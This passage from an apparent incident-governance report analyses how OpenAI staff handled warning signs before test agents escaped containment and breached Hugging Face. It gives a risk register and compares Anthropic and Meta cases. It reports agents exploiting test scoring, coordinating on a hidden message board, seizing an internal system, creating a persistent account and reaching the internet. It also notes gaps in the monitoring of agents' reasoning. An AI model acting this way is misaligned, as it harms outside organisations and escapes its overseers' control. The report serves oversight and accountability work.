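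Outside investigators can reach different conclusions from the company. OpenAI says the agents went to Hugging Face for solutions to the test. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked so that they could exploit it. No independent investigator has examined the people involved in a similar way.

### Who knew, who decided and whom they told

Four groups appear in OpenAI's account:

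- The internal team that saw the message board and the internet access in May. OpenAI does not say whom the team told.
- The on-call staff who handled the alert on 27 June. They advised against stopping the test, though it isn't clear whether anyone above them considered the question.
- The responders and leaders who dealt with the compromised software store on 5 and 6 July. OpenAI does not name whoever approved the restart.
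- Executives, who received regular reports once the company understood the scale of the incident.

The most useful fact for an assessor is that the people handling the compromise lacked information about the message board that colleagues already had. OpenAI writes that the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" on 5 and 6 July. But one team had seen agents using it about six weeks earlier, and on-call staff had investigated activity involving it nine days earlier, though they may not have understood at the time what OpenAI now describes.

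Two bodies at OpenAI could have intervened, the Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders and the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says its investigation and repairs have been subject to review through its safety governance processes, and it describes the two bodies' roles in those processes. It doesn't say when either body first heard about the events of May, June or early July. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but nobody was proposing a release when the tests restarted.

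### Interests and discretion points

The obvious competing interest is the launch schedule. If executives did tell worried staff that tests had to move quickly, the people judging the warning were also responsible for a deadline that acting on it would have put at risk. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved. An assessor would want to know whether Brockman's or Stuckey's pay or targets depended on launch dates. Their general involvement in security does not show that either of them answered the emails or approved the restart.

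However, the launch schedule is a weaker explanation for this incident than it first appears, because METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release. The remaining 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. A deadline could still have mattered, for example if the same team had to finish other tests, but nobody has shown that it did. A researcher's wish to get results, or habit, could explain the restart equally well.

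Some people stood to gain from caution. A security team that stops a test avoids blame for any harm the test might have caused, and can cite the scare when it asks for a larger budget.

OpenAI's staff had at least four discretion points: whether a warning sign justified stopping a test, who had to approve a restart, when strange behaviour by agents became an incident to report to leaders, and when to tell outsiders. The company now plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate and to "clarify decision rights" over pausing tests, notifying affected parties and approving restoration. This suggests the old rules were unclear, though OpenAI already had an incident response plan.

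### The risk register

The scores run from 1 to 5. Likelihood is the chance that a weakness leads to at least one poor safety decision in a year. It combines decisions caused by pressure, self-interest or habit because an outsider usually can't tell these causes apart. A 1 means less than 5%, a 2 means 5–20%, a 3 means 20–50%, a 4 means 50–80% and a 5 means more than 80%.

The impact score measures harm to outsiders. A score of 3 means harm that outsiders can mostly repair, a 4 means serious harm to another organisation, and a 5 means a catastrophe as California's SB 53 defines it. The register shows likelihood and impact separately instead of multiplying them.

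Each score uses only what people at OpenAI could have known on the day of the decision.

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood without controls | Existing controls | Likelihood with controls | Treatment and person responsible | Sign of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executives with a launch date dismiss a warning about tests | 4 | 4 | Reporting channels, access to the board | 3 | Send a copy of each warning to the board committee and answer it in writing. Committee chair | Every warning has an answer within ten working days |
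| On-call staff let a suspicious test continue | 4 | 5 | Automatic alerts, trained responders | 4 | Pause unless someone outside the testing team agrees to continue. Head of security | Staff pause within 30 minutes in surprise drills |
| Tests restart before anyone explains what the agents did | 4 | 5 | Security repairs | 3 | Require a written explanation and a second signature. Head of safety | No restart without both, and no similar escape within 90 days |
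| Overseers hear about an escape too late | 3 | 4 | Safety Advisory Group, board committee | Not scored | Report every escape to both within 24 hours. Head of incident response | Hours between detection and report |
| The company tells outsiders too late or too little | 3 | 4 | Legal duties, victims' own investigations | 2 | Tell victims within 24 hours and publish the main facts within 72. General counsel | Deadlines met, and few facts that outsiders publish first |

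Dismissed warnings have an impact score of 4 because a poorly monitored test of hacking ability could seriously harm another organisation. Every developer has launch dates, and the executives who set them often hear the complaints, so the likelihood would be 4 without controls. Reporting channels lower it to 3, but only if staff are willing to go over an executive's head. If the executives' alleged reply is genuine, the likelihood should return to 4. An assessor who can't verify the exchange should report 3 and state that the score rises to 4 if the reply is genuine.

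Suspicious tests also get an impact of 4, for the same reason. Without an alarm, a test would almost certainly continue, so the likelihood is 5. OpenAI's alarm worked on 27 June and people investigated promptly. This gets only one point because staff must look at a test after an alert but don't have to stop it. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for severe alerts covers much of the proposed treatment, which would add only the outside opinion and the drills.

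**Early restarts.** After the discovery on 5 July, OpenAI rebuilt the software store, removed a shared password, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the supplier. These repairs were substantial for two days' work, and they lower the likelihood from 5 to 3. It stays at 3 because the repairs closed one route without addressing why the agents had tried to get out. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, but an assessor scoring the earlier decision to restart cannot use that fact. The impact is 4 because responders already knew that the agents could take over a system they were only supposed to use.

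A stricter assessor might raise the impact score for early restarts from 4 to 5, arguing that agents with this ability could have hit a hospital network instead. Under the rule proposed earlier, every risk with an impact of 5 goes to the board, so directors would have heard about the restart only if it had received the higher score.

The risk that overseers hear the news late scores 3 for impact because other people could also have stopped the tests. Its likelihood without controls is 4 because managers are rarely quick to report their own failures. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the two overseers heard and when, so any score for the controls would be a guess.

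### The decision on when to disclose

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI staff to examine their own agents. On 20 July they found a connection between the agents and the break-in and told Hugging Face. They told the public the next day.

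That was fast, but the likelihood score is as low as 2 because OpenAI had little opportunity to delay. Hugging Face had already found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation and would probably have identified the source. The speed is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if no victim had noticed. Without outside pressure the likelihood would be 4, because a company that discloses an escape risks lawsuits, regulation and bad press. The impact is 3 because late disclosure leaves other organisations less time to change stolen passwords, but they can repair most of the resulting damage.

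OpenAI had more freedom in deciding how much to disclose. Forlini (2026) contrasts the two companies' accounts from late July in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI presented further details at a security conference and published its long technical report on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement. Some matters remained undisclosed even then, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A company may have good reasons to wait, since early details can be wrong or help other attackers. Announcing a date for the full report in advance would let outsiders tell careful checking from stalling.

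OpenAI had also faced an earlier decision about disclosure. On 6 July it told the supplier about the flaw in the software store, but apparently did not tell the public that its agents had taken control of an internal system. The leaders responding to the compromise may not have known of any effect on outsiders at that point. A rule that covers only harm to others would have let OpenAI not disclose the compromise, which is why under the register every escape goes to the overseers, even if it seems harmless.

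### Controlling for hindsight

Readers of the record know how the incident ended, so each warning sign looks clearer to them than it did at the time. One of the outside investigators titled an essay about the incident *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If the attack surprised a specialist, it would be unfair to expect an on-call engineer to have predicted it.

The alert on 27 June was for agents scanning the internal network. Scanning is fairly natural in a hacking test, so the staff who saw the alert had some reason to think the scanning was harmless. By 5 July, responders had found that agents controlled a system and had created a lasting account for themselves, which no test required. On the evidence available at the time, the decision to restart is harder to defend than the advice on 27 June.

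Staff did not need to foresee the attack in order to justify a pause. Suppose a pause costs $200,000 in lost time and a break-in costs everyone affected $20 million. The pause is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a break-in by more than:

$200,000 ÷ $20,000,000 = 1%

If a pause would lead staff to find and fix the problem only half the time, the chance of a break-in would have to be above 2% to justify pausing. The amounts are invented, but a pause often does much less harm than an escape. The calculation changes if the system raises hundreds of alerts a month, because pausing for every one would make testing impossible.

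Warnings have the same problem, because journalists look for the emails that predicted a disaster and few people remember the false alarms. If staff had been warning about security since before late 2022, as the people who spoke to Reuters say, a warning in any one month was weak evidence that an attack would soon follow. An assessor should ask for every warning about testing from the previous year and count how many proved right.

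A better check would give reviewers who don't know the outcome the file as it stood on 6 July, with names changed, mixed in with files on alerts that came to nothing. If most of them would have restarted the tests, the procedure needs changing, but the person who approved the restart made an ordinary decision. If most would have waited, the assessor should look harder for pressure on that person. OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it is still reviewing how it handles such signals.

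### The same questions in two other cases

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns. Days earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after one got past new safeguards and reached the internet, according to 凤凰网.

The other case involves Anthropic, whose models broke into outside companies' systems during tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic traced three of these incidents to the same mistake by Irregular, a contractor that helped run the tests. Meta had a similar incident and blamed Irregular for wrongly allowing internet access. Irregular said it had resolved the issues and was developing new standards for safe testing.

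The table gives the likelihood of each risk with the controls in place at the time:

| Risk | OpenAI restarts tests, July | OpenAI withholds Astra, September | Anthropic's test breaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executives dismiss a warning | 3 | 2 | Not scored |
| Suspicious activity continues | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Work resumes without an explanation | 3 | 1 | Not scored |
| Overseers hear too late | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
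| Outsiders hear too late or too little | 2 | 2 | 3 |

For the Astra decision, dismissed warnings score 2 because researchers' concerns reached someone who acted on them publicly. Suspicious activity scores 3 because, although OpenAI had its 30-minute rule by then, its review found earlier unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed. The chance of resuming without an explanation scores 1 because training had stopped and a full review was under way. Disclosure stays at 2 because regulators, journalists and Hugging Face's users were watching the company closely.

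Anthropic gets a 4 for suspicious activity because the same error let its models out three times. Unless the three breaches happened at about the same time, somebody had a chance to notice the first and prevent the others. It gets a 3 for disclosure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed their cases in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, but outsiders can't tell how long Anthropic had known. The available evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic's staff had warned anyone or what the company required before tests resumed.

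The scores vary between cases, so the tool can be used to distinguish some decisions. The two OpenAI decisions differ by only one or two points on three of the risks. Two reasonable assessors could disagree by a point, and whoever scores the Astra decision already knows that it was cautious. Scrutiny was also far greater in September than in early July. Several assessors would have to score many decisions without knowing the outcomes before anyone could trust the difference.

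The map of interests did not help to distinguish between the two decisions, because OpenAI had at least as much to lose commercially by withholding a new model in September as by delaying some tests in July. The procedure had changed, and so had outside attention. This is a reason for an assessor with limited time to spend more of it on who can stop an activity than on who owns shares.

Anthropic's case also shows that the register is incomplete. None of its five risks covers a contractor who says a test is sealed off from the internet when it isn't. Like a supplier who certifies its own ambulances, the contractor has an interest in appearing competent and winning the next contract. An assessor should add this risk and have someone at the developer check the connection before each test. A register built from one incident tends to fit that incident too closely.

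### What an assessor would need to see

Several questions have no answer in public documents:

| Unanswered question | Access needed |
| --- | --- |
| Who approved the restart on 7 July, and why? | Approvals and messages from 27 June to 7 July |
| When did the two overseers learn of each escape? | Their minutes, briefing papers and emails |
| What did the executives reply to the two employees, and which tests did the emails concern? | The full exchange, with dates |
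| Did anyone in the decision chain gain from speed? | Bonus terms and launch targets |
| How unusual were the warning signs? | All alerts and staff warnings from the previous year |

The assessor would also need to question the on-call staff without their managers present and speak to the researchers who worked on the investigation. Some staff may be wary of talking because OpenAI has since fired three employees who, NPR reports, say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI disputes this.

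METR's researchers had remarkable access to the agents' reasoning, and an assessor would need comparable access to people's messages. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, required by law if companies won't grant it. METR has proposed that companies log such incidents and submit the most serious to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The proposal centres on why agents misbehave, but the same investigators, or the external auditors that developers agreed to hire under the White House accord, could also ask who let the agents continue.

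### Causes that no integrity tool would have found

Much of what went wrong was technical. The agents exploited flaws in the software store that nobody, including its supplier, had known about. They had also learned during training that probing their surroundings could earn a reward. An honest, well-supervised company with no launch dates could have made the same mistakes.

The test was partly broken. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, probably because agents with an impossible task had the most reason to cheat. Interviews about conflicts of interest would not have revealed this flaw in the test, or the error at Meta, where a model was told to attack a fictitious company and found a real one with a website of the same name.

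Monitoring is harder to classify, because building a monitor is a technical problem but somebody decides which activities it covers. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to read models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had already used this kind of monitoring, mostly on its staff's use of coding agents, but had not extended it to tests like this one. If the newspaper's report of the two employees' emails is accurate, at least two people thought the coverage was wrong and told the executives who could have changed it.
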